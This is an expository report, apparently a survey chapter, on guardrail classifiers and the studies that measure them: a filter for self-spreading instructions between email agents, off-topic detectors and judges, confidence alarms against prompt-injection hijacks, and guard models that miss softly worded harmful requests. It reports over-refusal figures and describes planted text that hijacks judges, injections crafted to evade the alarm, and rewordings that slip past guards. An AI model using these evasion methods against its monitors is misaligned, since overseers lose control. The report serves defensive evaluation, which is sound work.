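where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Xiao planted 72 versions of a harmless instruction to do a small calculation and pass the instruction on. Some versions were reworded, reformatted or encoded. A reply counted as spreading the instruction only if the next two agents both did the calculation with new numbers, so copying an old result did not count. This test does not use DonkeyRail's score.

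The agents ran on either GPT-6 Luna, a fast, low-cost model, or GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matches OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Luna spread the instruction in 19 of 72 cases and Sol in none, so recall can be calculated only for Luna.

### A threshold that did not carry over

To measure false positives, Xiao had each model write 384 legitimate replies. A quarter were ordinary acknowledgements, and the rest quoted an email, paraphrased one or reused one as a template at the user's request. Xiao used 192 of the replies to calibrate a threshold and the other 192, which had different request wordings and email formats, to test it.

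One threshold was the default, 0.5. For the other, Xiao ranked the 192 calibration scores and set the threshold just above the fourth highest, so that at most three replies, or 1.6%, could trigger an alert. None did with either model, which can happen only if the four highest scores were identical.

| Model and threshold | Spreading replies caught (recall) | Legitimate replies flagged (false-positive rate) |
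|---|---|---|
| Luna, 0.5 | 11 of 19 (58%) | 70 of 192 (36%) |
| Luna, calibrated | 1 of 19 (5%) | 15 of 192 (8%) |
| Sol, 0.5 | none to catch | 98 of 192 (51%) |
| Sol, calibrated | none to catch | 69 of 192 (36%) |

At the calibrated threshold, the filter lost nearly all of its recall and still far exceeded its false-positive target. If the calibration replies had been independent samples of the test traffic, zero alerts among 192 would have implied a false-positive rate below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. The test rates were 8% and 36% because the traffic had changed. Xiao changed the wordings and the formats together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

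In an earlier run, the calibration and test replies came from requests with the same wordings. The calibrated threshold produced no false alarms in the test, but it caught none of the 13 replies that spread the instruction. A company with a lot of real user traffic can calibrate on a much wider range of requests than Xiao's 24 templates.

### Copying without harm, and harm without copying

At the 0.5 threshold, almost all the false positives came from tasks that required copying. DonkeyRail flagged none of the acknowledgements and two of 48 paraphrases from each model, but it flagged all 96 of Sol's quotations and reused templates. Luna had fewer false positives partly because it often failed to copy the text in full. DonkeyRail flagged every quotation or template reply that Luna completed. If the system had blocked flagged replies, Sol's completed tasks would have dropped from 188 to 93.

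These rates depend heavily on the mix of tasks, and half of the legitimate replies were quotations or templates. If only one reply in 20 were a quotation or template and the rest were split evenly between acknowledgements and paraphrases, Luna's rates for each task would give an overall false-positive rate of about 5.5%, which would still be a nuisance in a busy inbox.

The missed replies, by contrast, had little overlap with the original email, because an agent can change most of an instruction's words without removing its effect. One reformatted reply scored only 0.013, so DonkeyRail classified it as safe, yet both agents that followed carried out the instruction.

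Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because a randomly chosen reply that spread the instruction scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one 64% of the time, and only 41% of the time in the earlier run.

DonkeyRail had looked almost perfect on its own test data, where it caught all 1,495 positive examples and flagged 29 of 1,500 negative ones. But examples were labeled positive exactly when the reply contained a certain fixed phrase, so a classifier that measures copied text, as DonkeyRail does, would score well. None of the Luna replies in Xiao's two runs contained the phrase, including those that spread the instruction.

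Xiao also found mistakes in the published error rates for all 21 versions of the classifier. The code had estimated the rates at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between other thresholds instead of counting the errors. For one version, it reported a false-positive rate of 50% when the true rate was 1.5%.

An embedding filter would probably catch more of the paraphrased instructions, as API7's results suggest, but would have the same trouble with quotations, because the text alone cannot show whether the copying was permitted. Xiao illustrates this with 64 pairs of cases in which the task, the stored email and the reply were identical but the sharing policy differed. Any classifier given only the text must get one case in each pair wrong. A simple check that was also given the policy got all 128 cases right.

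The recall figure is much less certain than the finding about copying. It is based on 19 replies from one model, all carrying the same basic instruction, and Xiao's 95% interval runs from 35% to 77%. The emails were synthetic, and each agent always read the previous agent's reply, which would not always happen in a real inbox. Sol spread no instructions in the experiment, so the results do not establish that DonkeyRail would catch one if Sol did.

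## Detecting off-topic requests with trained encoders and prompted judges

An off-topic detector keeps an assistant to its stated purpose. The export-control filters did this for a single chatbot, and an expert had to write example questions. In 2024, Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency set out to build a detector that would work for many chatbots and be ready before any of them had users. Their example of the problem is a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. A chatbot that readily answers harmless off-topic requests like this may also give legal or medical advice that its owner never approved.

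Telling the main model to stay on topic helps, but not reliably. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave open-weight models the system prompts of 21 specialised assistants and asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. Three of the larger models failed to refuse 12% of these questions on average. When the researchers disguised the questions as on-topic, the same models failed to refuse 83%. (The 71% in the paper's summary is the difference between these two rates.) Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also refused 27% of the legitimate ones. Newer models may well do better.

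### Training data without users

Before launch, a developer has no real prompts to learn from, and nobody can list every subject that a tax chatbot should decline. Chua and colleagues made their own data in three steps:

1. They described the problem in words. A user prompt is off-topic if it is irrelevant to the system prompt. They also noted edge cases, such as very short prompts and prompts in several languages.
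2. They had GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, invent system prompts and write on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each. To keep the examples varied, they changed the lengths and inserted random seed words. This produced more than 2 million pairs, with a balance of on-topic and off-topic prompts.
3. They trained small classifiers to read a system prompt and a user prompt together and estimate the probability that the user prompt is off-topic.

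The classifier takes the system prompt as input, so a developer can use it for a new chatbot without retraining it or collecting examples. In principle, the same classifier can flag a question about sourdough as off-topic for a tax chatbot and accept it for a bakery's. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also trained on generated examples, but their written rules describe harmful content rather than a chatbot's purpose.

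### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

A bi-encoder processes the system prompt and the user's request separately and compares the results. All the embedding filters in the earlier sections work this way. The program has to embed the system prompt only once, but the model has to summarise it without the request as input.

A travel insurance assistant might have a system prompt saying that it handles cancellations and lost baggage but not medical claims. A user asks whether the policy pays for an ankle broken while skiing. The embeddings of the system prompt and the question both mostly reflect travel insurance, so they are likely to be close together, and the words "not medical claims" hardly affect how close they are.

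A cross-encoder joins the system prompt and the request and processes them as one text. Its attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, can link "ankle" in the request directly to "not medical claims" in the system prompt. A cross-encoder can therefore detect exclusions and conditions that a single embedding would blur, but it has to process the whole system prompt again for every request.

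Chua and colleagues trained a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. Their bi-encoder is a compromise between the two designs, because extra layers let the two processed prompts attend to each other before the final classification. They built it on an embedding model with only 33 million parameters, which accepts much longer system prompts than the cross-encoder does. The two models ran at similar speeds on the same modest graphics chip, with the bi-encoder taking 27 milliseconds per pair of prompts and the cross-encoder taking 31.

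### Results on generated prompts

The researchers tested both models and several simpler methods on 17,201 generated pairs held out from training. The last column below was added for this report and is calculated from the other two, assuming that half of the test pairs were off-topic.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two prompts | 97% | 42% | 1% |
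| Nearest of six stored examples | 94% | 63% | 4% |
| Cross-encoder before training on the pairs | 53% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-4o told to ignore irrelevant prompts | 94% | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini as a prompted judge | 95% | 99% | 5% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% | 1% |

Cosine similarity missed 58% of the off-topic prompts, partly because a system prompt and a user's question are different kinds of text. For example, "my suitcase never arrived" doesn't much resemble the system prompt "You are a claims assistant", even though it is on-topic.

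Before it was trained on the generated pairs, the cross-encoder flagged most of the legitimate prompts. Its earlier training had taught it to rate whether two sentences mean the same thing, which a question and a set of instructions almost never do. After training on the pairs, the same model was the best method in the table, so the improvement came from the data rather than the architecture.

GPT-4o mini's flags would be less reliable than the trained cross-encoder's in real traffic, even though the two models' results look close. If only 2% of prompts are off-topic, about two thirds of the cross-encoder's flags would be correct, compared with a little over a quarter of GPT-4o mini's.

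Some developers still use plain cosine similarity. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that rejects a question if its average similarity to the passages retrieved from railway documents is below 0.3. Cosine similarity is probably better suited to this than to comparing a question with a system prompt, because the passages at least discuss the subject.

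### When a score of 0.7 means 70%

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often prompts are off-topic. For example, about 70% of the prompts that score about 0.7 should be off-topic. Chua and colleagues found that the cross-encoder was close to well calibrated on the generated test data. Its calibration was best for scores below 0.2, where it is confident that a prompt is on-topic.

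Good calibration makes a threshold easier to choose because the score approximates the probability that a prompt is off-topic. The agency has used the detector internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers suggest that developers could also let through prompts with middling scores and attach a warning to the answer.

A score calibrated on one mix of prompts is miscalibrated on another. If half the prompts in the calibration set are off-topic, a score of 0.7 means the odds that a prompt is off-topic are 7 to 3, or 70%. If only 2% of prompts in deployment are off-topic, legitimate prompts outnumber them 49 to 1, so the same score means odds of 7 to 147, or about 4.5%. A score of 0.99 means about 67%. The scores still rank prompts in the same order, so a developer can still use a threshold, but a threshold of 0.5 will also block prompts that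 are probably legitimate.

### Limits of synthetic prompts

GPT-4o generated both the training prompts and the test prompts, so a classifier could score well by learning patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing. Chua and colleagues tested for this with prompts from other models. The cross-encoder's recall stayed at 99% on 326 pairs from Gemini and Claude models but fell to 94% on nearly 30,000 pairs from Llama 3.1.

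The drop is modest, but language models wrote all of these prompts. Real users make typing errors and send messages such as "and the second one?", which can't be understood without the rest of the conversation. Both classifiers were slightly weaker on short prompts, and neither was designed to read earlier messages.

The encoders looked weaker when tested on harmful prompts from outside collections. The researchers reasoned that a request for help with a crime is off-topic for any business chatbot, so they paired such prompts with random system prompts. The bi-encoder caught 82% to 99% of them, depending on the collection, and the cross-encoder caught 68% to 83%. The cross-encoder had done best on GPT-4o's prompts but did worse than the bi-encoder on every outside collection. Perhaps it had learned more of GPT-4o's habits, although nobody tested that explanation.

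One of the collections also contains harmless prompts, which the researchers seem to have paired with random system prompts too. Nearly all of these pairs would be off-topic, so a perfect off-topic detector would flag them. The bi-encoder's precision of 84% suggests that it did not flag most of them. If so, it was responding more to suspicious content than to irrelevance.

The method also needs a narrow system prompt, since hardly anything is off-topic for a general assistant. Chua and colleagues treat the generated data as a starting point and recommend labelling real prompts after launch and retraining on them.

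### Judges that state their confidence

A developer who uses a prompted judge can skip training. OpenAI made the open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard for this work, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* has the developer put the written policy in the system message and the text to classify in the user message. The developer can then change the policy by editing the system message.

OpenAI's Guardrails library includes a judge for off-topic requests. The sample policy in OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* limits the assistant to customer support for an online shop, including order status, returns and shipping. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence from 0 to 1, and the developer sets a confidence threshold, which is 0.7 in the sample. The judge can also explain its verdict, but OpenAI advises turning this off in production to save money.

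In OpenAI's sample result, the judge does not flag the request, yet it reports a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.7. The 0.85 presumably means that the judge is confident the request is on-topic, rather than that the request is far off-topic. Blocking would then require both an off-topic verdict and a confidence of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold would block more of the requests that the judge labels off-topic, but none that it wrongly labels on-topic. With Chua and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, a low enough threshold can catch any request.

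A flag means that the content falls outside the business scope, but an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation page defined it as showing whether the content "aligns with your business scope".

### Whether stated confidence is a probability

The judge writes its confidence as text, and nothing forces that number to match how often the judge is right. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that language models mostly state confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. If a judge does this, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 will give almost the same results, while moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 may change the results a lot.

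The probability that a model assigns to the word "off-topic" is a different signal. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), either signal can be well calibrated when the other is not. *Position* (2026) adds that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. Mozilla.ai leaves the score field empty for *gpt oss safeguard* because, according to its documentation, the model gives a verdict, "not a calibrated probability".

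Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured how far off such statements are. Their judges compared pairs of answers and picked the better one, a different task from spotting off-topic requests. The researchers grouped the verdicts by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in group) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

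Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It states 95% confidence in 60 of them and is right on 48, or 80%. It states 85% confidence in the other 40 and is right on 26, or 65%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17, so its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average.

Six judges had calibration errors of 7 to 21 points on a collection of questions with objectively correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The judge with the largest error was off by only 0.7 points on an easier collection. Radharapu and colleagues explain that high accuracy hides overconfidence. A judge that reports 95% confidence every time looks perfectly calibrated on questions where it is right 95% of the time. Developers who test a judge on obvious cases may therefore overestimate how reliable its confidence is.

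The researchers got better estimates by training a small linear model on the judge's internal activity to predict whether each verdict was right. This reduced the error on the harder collection to between 2 and 8 points. On the easier collection, the linear model was too cautious, and stated confidence did better for all six judges. The method also needs access to the judge's internals, which users of a hosted judge don't have.

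### Tuning the judge's threshold

A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if it tends to be higher for correct flags than for false ones. The developer then has to find the threshold by testing, much as API7's customers do with cosine similarity.

OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) tests an off-topic judge for an investment firm's assistant. The judge correctly classified all 21 test prompts, 12 off-topic and nine on-topic. This is encouraging, but a judge that wrongly flags one in five legitimate prompts would still get all nine on-topic prompts right about 13% of the time.

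The guide also includes a program that adjusts thresholds automatically. It started the jailbreak judge's threshold at 0.95, where the judge caught six of eight attempts, then lowered it to 0.90, where the judge caught all eight with no false positives. The judge's stated confidence for the two extra attempts was probably between 0.90 and 0.95, which fits the clustering that Xiong and colleagues found.

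The program adjusted the off-topic judge in the same run, with worse results. An automatic tuner needs labels for every judge it adjusts, but the test prompts had labels only for jailbreaks. The program therefore counted every off-topic flag as a false positive and recorded a recall of zero. It responded by lowering the threshold, first to 0.90 and then to 0.85, which could only produce more flags.

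### Instructions hidden in the judged text

An attacker can hijack a prompted judge by putting instructions to it in the text it is judging. If the judge follows them, it returns the label the attacker wants. Because that label is one of the permitted answers, the program that receives it has no obvious sign that anything went wrong.

Low confidence is one possible sign that a prompt injection has hijacked a model. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could use this sign to catch hijacks. Their models sorted news articles into four topics, and the researchers planted text in the articles to make the models choose a wrong topic. The tests covered three language models (GPT-6 Luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash) and two decision models (Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14), which only choose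 among given options.

The study used the probabilities each model assigned to the labels, not a confidence level written in its output. The alarm score is 1 minus the highest label probability. If a model gives "sports" a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.10. An alarm sends the article to a person for review.

### Limiting false alarms to 5%

Yao and colleagues set the threshold with a split-conformal rule, which limits how often clean articles trigger the alarm. The developer scores *n* clean articles and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score at position

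*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 19 clean articles and a limit of 5%, *k* = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new clean article comes from the same source, each of the 20 articles is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above the other 19 and triggering a false alarm. Ties can only lower that chance.

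The rule's 5% limit on false alarms holds for uncalibrated scores with any distribution, as long as new articles resemble the calibration articles. The limit applies to the average over many possible sets of calibration articles. In the largest test, which used 500 calibration articles and 400 others, the false-alarm rates were between 4.2% and 5.5%. The rule uses only clean articles, so it does not guarantee how many hijacks the alarm will catch.

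### What the alarm caught

Low confidence looked like a good signal when the researchers only ranked the answers. In an earlier test with 15 planted texts, a randomly chosen hijacked answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen clean one 92% to 93% of the time. The alarm did much worse. The table gives results from the largest test for two planted texts, one written without regard to the alarm and one written to defeat it.

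| Model | Ordinary text: articles hijacked | Ordinary text: hijacks missed | Text written to defeat the alarm: articles hijacked | Text written to defeat the alarm: hijacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

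The alarm missed so many hijacks because the models were nearly certain about most clean articles. With false alarms limited to 5% of clean articles, only the least confident answers could trigger it. In a smaller test with three language models, the alarm went off only when a model gave its chosen label a probability below about 0.62 to 0.72, depending on the model. Many hijacked answers were more confident than that, though still less confident than a typical clean answer.

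The text written to defeat the alarm gave the hijacked answers about the same confidence as clean ones, and the attacker did not need to query the model or know the threshold. Doubling the false-alarm limit to 10% hardly helped, since the alarm still missed at least 86% of these hijacks on the three language models.

The share of ordinary hijacks that the alarm misses also depends on the choice of calibration articles. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 calibration articles for GPT-6 Luna instead of using all 500, that share mostly ranged from 24% to 64%. A developer with a small calibration set could easily misjudge how well the alarm works.

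The danger also applies to off-topic detection, a similar task to news sorting, because an off-topic judge also labels text that a stranger wrote. Yao and colleagues also cite evidence that planted text can lower a guardrail model's reported confidence.

### Second answers and clearer boundaries

A program could ask for a second answer and raise an alarm if the two disagree. When text written to defeat the alarm hijacked the first answer, this check failed whenever the second answer came from a language model. A different language model chose the attacker's label 99% to 100% of the time, and the original model also chose it every time when the researchers reworded the question and shuffled the options.

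Jev 1.14 was a more useful second opinion, since it gave the attacker's label for only 10% to 12% of these hijacks. Together, Jev and the confidence alarm missed 22 of 192 hijacks on Kimi-K3 and 23 of 193 on Qwen3.8-Flash. Jev could not be used this way with GPT-6 Luna, because the two models disagreed on 6% of clean articles, which alone exceeded the 5% limit. When the researchers searched for text that worked against Jev specifically, they hijacked 78% of articles.

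The best remedy was to put markers around each article and add explicit rules that the model must treat everything between them as data. The same planted text then hijacked only 2% of articles on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and accuracy on clean articles changed by at most one percentage point. A brief warning not to follow instructions in the article was much less effective. It stopped all the hijacks on Microsoft-Decision-1 but almost none on the three language models.

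On GPT-6 Luna, the planted text still hijacked 33% of articles when the rules came after the question, but only 3% when the same rules were in the system message. OpenAI's setup for gpt-oss-safeguard puts the policy and the judged text in separate messages, which is a sensible start, but Yao and colleagues did not test that model.

Chua and colleagues' encoders are probably harder to hijack in this way, because they only produce a score and were never trained to follow instructions. They may still be vulnerable to added on-topic vocabulary, as the export-control classifier was.

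## Guard models held to a fixed false-alarm limit

Guard models detect harms that hardly any service wants to assist, such as violence, fraud and weapons, so a developer can download one and put it in front of almost any chatbot. An off-topic detector, by contrast, checks whether a request suits one particular chatbot. Many guard models output only "safe" or "unsafe", with a strictness set by their training. A developer who can accept false positives on at most 1% of harmless prompts needs a model that outputs a score, so that they can set the threshold to meet that limit.

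### Turning a verdict into a score

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard model that Meta built by training a 7-billion-parameter language model on roughly 10,000 labelled exchanges. The guard's prompt has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories the text violates.

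In some training examples, the researchers removed the violated categories from the list in the prompt and changed the label to "safe". This taught the guard to apply only the listed categories, so a developer can remove a category without retraining. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a later version, covers 14 categories and eight languages.

The score comes from the probability of the verdict, as it does in Sharma and colleagues' classifier. *TWGuard* (2026) defines the score as *p* if the guard writes "unsafe" with probability *p*, and as 1 − *p* if it writes "safe" with probability *p*. A guard that writes "safe" with probability 0.97 gives a score of 0.03. *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses a guard that answers "Yes" or "No" instead, and adds the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", because one spelling may have only part of the total probability.

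### Setting the threshold on harmless prompts

To limit a guard's false alarms, developers can score a pool of harmless inputs and set the threshold near the top of those scores, much as Yao and colleagues did. For a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 0.99 quantile, the score that 99% of the pool does not exceed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) applies this rule to three prompt-injection detectors, then keeps each threshold fixed while the attacks change.

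Suppose the pool has 200 harmless prompts, whose five highest scores are 0.91, 0.64, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.22. Five restricted requests score 0.97, 0.88, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.04. For each false-alarm limit, the developer chooses the lowest threshold that stays within it.

| Limit on false positives | Harmless prompts flagged | Threshold | Restricted requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 of 200 | just above 0.64 | 2 of 5 |
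| 1% | 2 of 200 | just above 0.38 | 3 of 5 |
| 2% | 4 of 200 | just above 0.22 | 4 of 5 |

A small pool makes the threshold unreliable. With 200 prompts and a 1% limit, the threshold depends entirely on the third-highest score, which could easily have been different with another 200 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the true false-positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. A pool of 10,000 prompts narrows that range to between 0.8% and 1.2%, as long as future traffic resembles the pool.

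### What the main model would have answered

Comparisons of guard models, including the one by Artificial Analysis, usually count every harmful prompt equally. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, argues that this measures the wrong thing, because it makes no difference whether the guard flags a request that the main model would refuse anyway. A guard is useful only for the harmful requests that the main model would have answered.

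To find those requests, Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of each, which differ only in how openly they state the aim. Two language models checked this for every request. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of the requests and agreed in 97% and 100% of cases.

Karne then gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight chat model, each version eight times and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne calls 344 of the requests "flipped" because Gemma refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer one.

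A softer request might also be a milder one that Gemma was right to answer, so Karne graded the answers against the original requests. For 297 of the 344 flipped requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators checked a sample of 200 answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

Karne tested seven monitors on these requests. Each monitor used a threshold at which it flagged 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Four are guard models that read the text, and three read the main model's internal activity. One of those three, Latent Guard, compares that activity with its average over 100 harmful prompts and its average over 100 harmless ones.

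| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged: Gemma refused | Indirect requests flagged: Gemma answered | Flipped requests missed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
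| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Of the seven guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard missed the fewest flipped requests, but it looks like the worst on blunt, openly harmful ones. A developer who chose a guard by its recall on those blunt requests would have rejected the most useful model.

Ordinary recall can mislead because it counts flagged requests that the main model refuses anyway. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct versions, or about 500 requests, but Gemma had refused about 480 of those. The guard caught about 25 of the 71 direct requests that Gemma answered.

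Karne's argument is mostly right, though catching a request that the main model refuses has some value. A model that refuses a request eight times may comply on the ninth, or after a jailbreak, and a flag can alert the operator to a user who keeps trying. Which requests matter also depends on the main model. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests and had 470 flipped requests, and the best guard missed 195 of those 470.

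The results also provide little evidence about requests involving biological weapons. The language model used to reword the original requests refused 29 of them, most about biology, so Karne dropped those 29.

### Why the guard and the main model miss the same requests

Karne's explanation is that both models treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. They therefore rate a harmful request as less harmful when it is worded softly, so the guard lets it through and the main model answers it.

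To test this, Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt versions of the same request. Karne then added that difference to the guard's activity while it processed other indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. Among the requests that Gemma answered, the share the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference measured on harmless prompts raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that bluntness alone can trigger this guard, although Karne tried the intervention on only one guard.

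### Looser limits and second guards

When Karne loosened the false-alarm limit from 1% to 10%, the number of flipped requests that WildGuard missed fell from 177 to 39. Llama Guard 3 improved much less, from 321 to 272. A 10% limit is unworkable for most public services because harmful requests are so rare. Tightening the limit to 0.1% increased the misses, and Qwen3Guard missed all 344 flipped requests.

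In Karne's tests, flagging a request when either of two guards flagged it caught more flipped requests, but mostly because it also flagged more harmless prompts. With each guard's threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 108 flipped requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when Karne allowed it the same rate. When Karne raised both thresholds to keep the pair within 1%, the pair missed 163.

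Karne attributes the poor results of such pairs to guards missing the same requests, but for this pair the shared false-alarm limit matters more. Even if the two guards' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have missed about 149 requests at the higher thresholds, hardly fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two guards' rankings left only 133 misses, but this was the only one of the 21 possible pairs that beat the best single monitor.

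### Retraining the guard

Training helped far more than adjusting thresholds. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the rest, resetting the threshold each time to flag 1% of the WildChat pool. The second column gives recall on 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The last column covers harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

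| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | False positives: indirect harmless prompts | False positives: alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless prompts with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

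In the third row, the guard's training data included rewritten indirect prompts only with the label "unsafe", so it learned to flag indirect wording in general. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings removed most of the resulting false positives. Training for the last version also penalized changes to the original guard's scores on harmless prompts.

Training a guard model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can make it miss more harmful prompts. Karne added 1,350 such harmless prompts to the training data in the second row, and recall fell from 42% to 4%. Most of the added prompts approach a sensitive subject indirectly, so the guard apparently learned that indirect wording is safe. Developers often add such examples to reduce over-blocking, and this result suggests that they should also include harmful requests in the same style.

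### The same threshold on other traffic

A guard's threshold can fail on new traffic, as DonkeyRail's did. Karne built a second pool from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. The thresholds set on WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of this pool, depending on the monitor. At those rates, a million harmless requests would produce 20,000 to 36,000 false flags instead of the 10,000 the developer expected.

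The guards were the same, but the prompts differed. In the LMSYS set, 79% of prompts were in English, compared with 46% in the WildChat pool, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained placeholders for removed personal details. Karne did not test which difference mattered.

The developer can restore the 1% rate by recalibrating on the new traffic, but this lowers recall. With thresholds set on LMSYS instead of WildChat, WildGuard missed 258 of the flipped requests, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245. The numbers in the main table therefore depend on the calibration data, although every monitor still caught refused requests more often than answered ones.

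The error can be larger when the calibration prompts are curated. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds at a 5% false-alarm limit on curated instructions and then applied them to real users' prompts. One detector that reads the main model's internal activity flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the main model. A simple text filter that looks for improbable strings of words flagged 12% to 17%.

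Tehabsim and colleagues also found that a small change in the false-alarm limit can greatly change recall. After they recalibrated the first detector on real traffic, it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts and caught 11% of one family of jailbreaks. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them, because the ones it had missed scored just below the earlier threshold.

Recalibration works only if harmful inputs still tend to score higher than harmless ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes threshold shift, in which the scores of harmless inputs have moved, from ranking collapse, in which the classifier no longer scores harmful inputs above harmless ones. In its tests of classifiers that screen combinations of images and text, a threshold set for 5% false positives on one collection flagged up to 79.5%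 of the harmless inputs in another. Recalibration brought the rate back to about 5%, but the classifiers then caught only 6% to 14% of harmful inputs, compared with a ceiling of 34% to 89% for that collection.

Attackers can also change harmless traffic deliberately to try to induce false positives, which deny service to legitimate users. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of attack.

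### Implied harm in robot instructions

Some models cannot refuse requests, so every request the guard misses gets through. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested guards in front of π0.5, a model that takes written instructions and camera images and can only output robot movements.

The researchers gave a robot five ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on the stove, along with harmful reasons for doing them. They wrote 51 reasons in three versions: one implied the harm, one stated it as a fact and one announced it as the aim. Each reason also had a harmless counterpart of similar length. The robot completed the task in 95% to 97% of runs, whatever the reason.

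With thresholds set to flag 1% of the WildChat pool, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that announced the harm, 0% to 33% of those that stated it as a fact, and 0% to 6% of those that implied it. Human annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of the implied versions, so most were not too ambiguous to judge. They also saw it in 10% of the harmless counterparts.

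Because chat prompts don't represent robot traffic well, Karne and Balaji recalibrated the guards on 71 harmless robot instructions. The table first shows how well the scores separate harmful instructions from their harmless counterparts, measured by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. The next two columns give the share of runs with implied harm in which the robot completed the task and the guard raised no flag, first at the threshold that flags one of the 71 instructions and then at the one that flags seven. The last column gives false alarms among the 51 harmless counterparts at the seven-flag threshold.

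| Guard | AUC, implied harm | AUC, harm stated as fact | Missed, 1 of 71 flagged | Missed, 7 of 71 flagged | Harmless counterparts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 75% | 62% | 2 of 51 |
| WildGuard | 0.95 | 0.98 | 58% | 13% | 5 of 51 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.74 | 0.99 | 90% | 33% | 13 of 51 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.96 | 1.00 | 81% | 36% | 0 of 51 |

The strict version of Qwen3Guard also counts its middle verdict, "Controversial", as unsafe.

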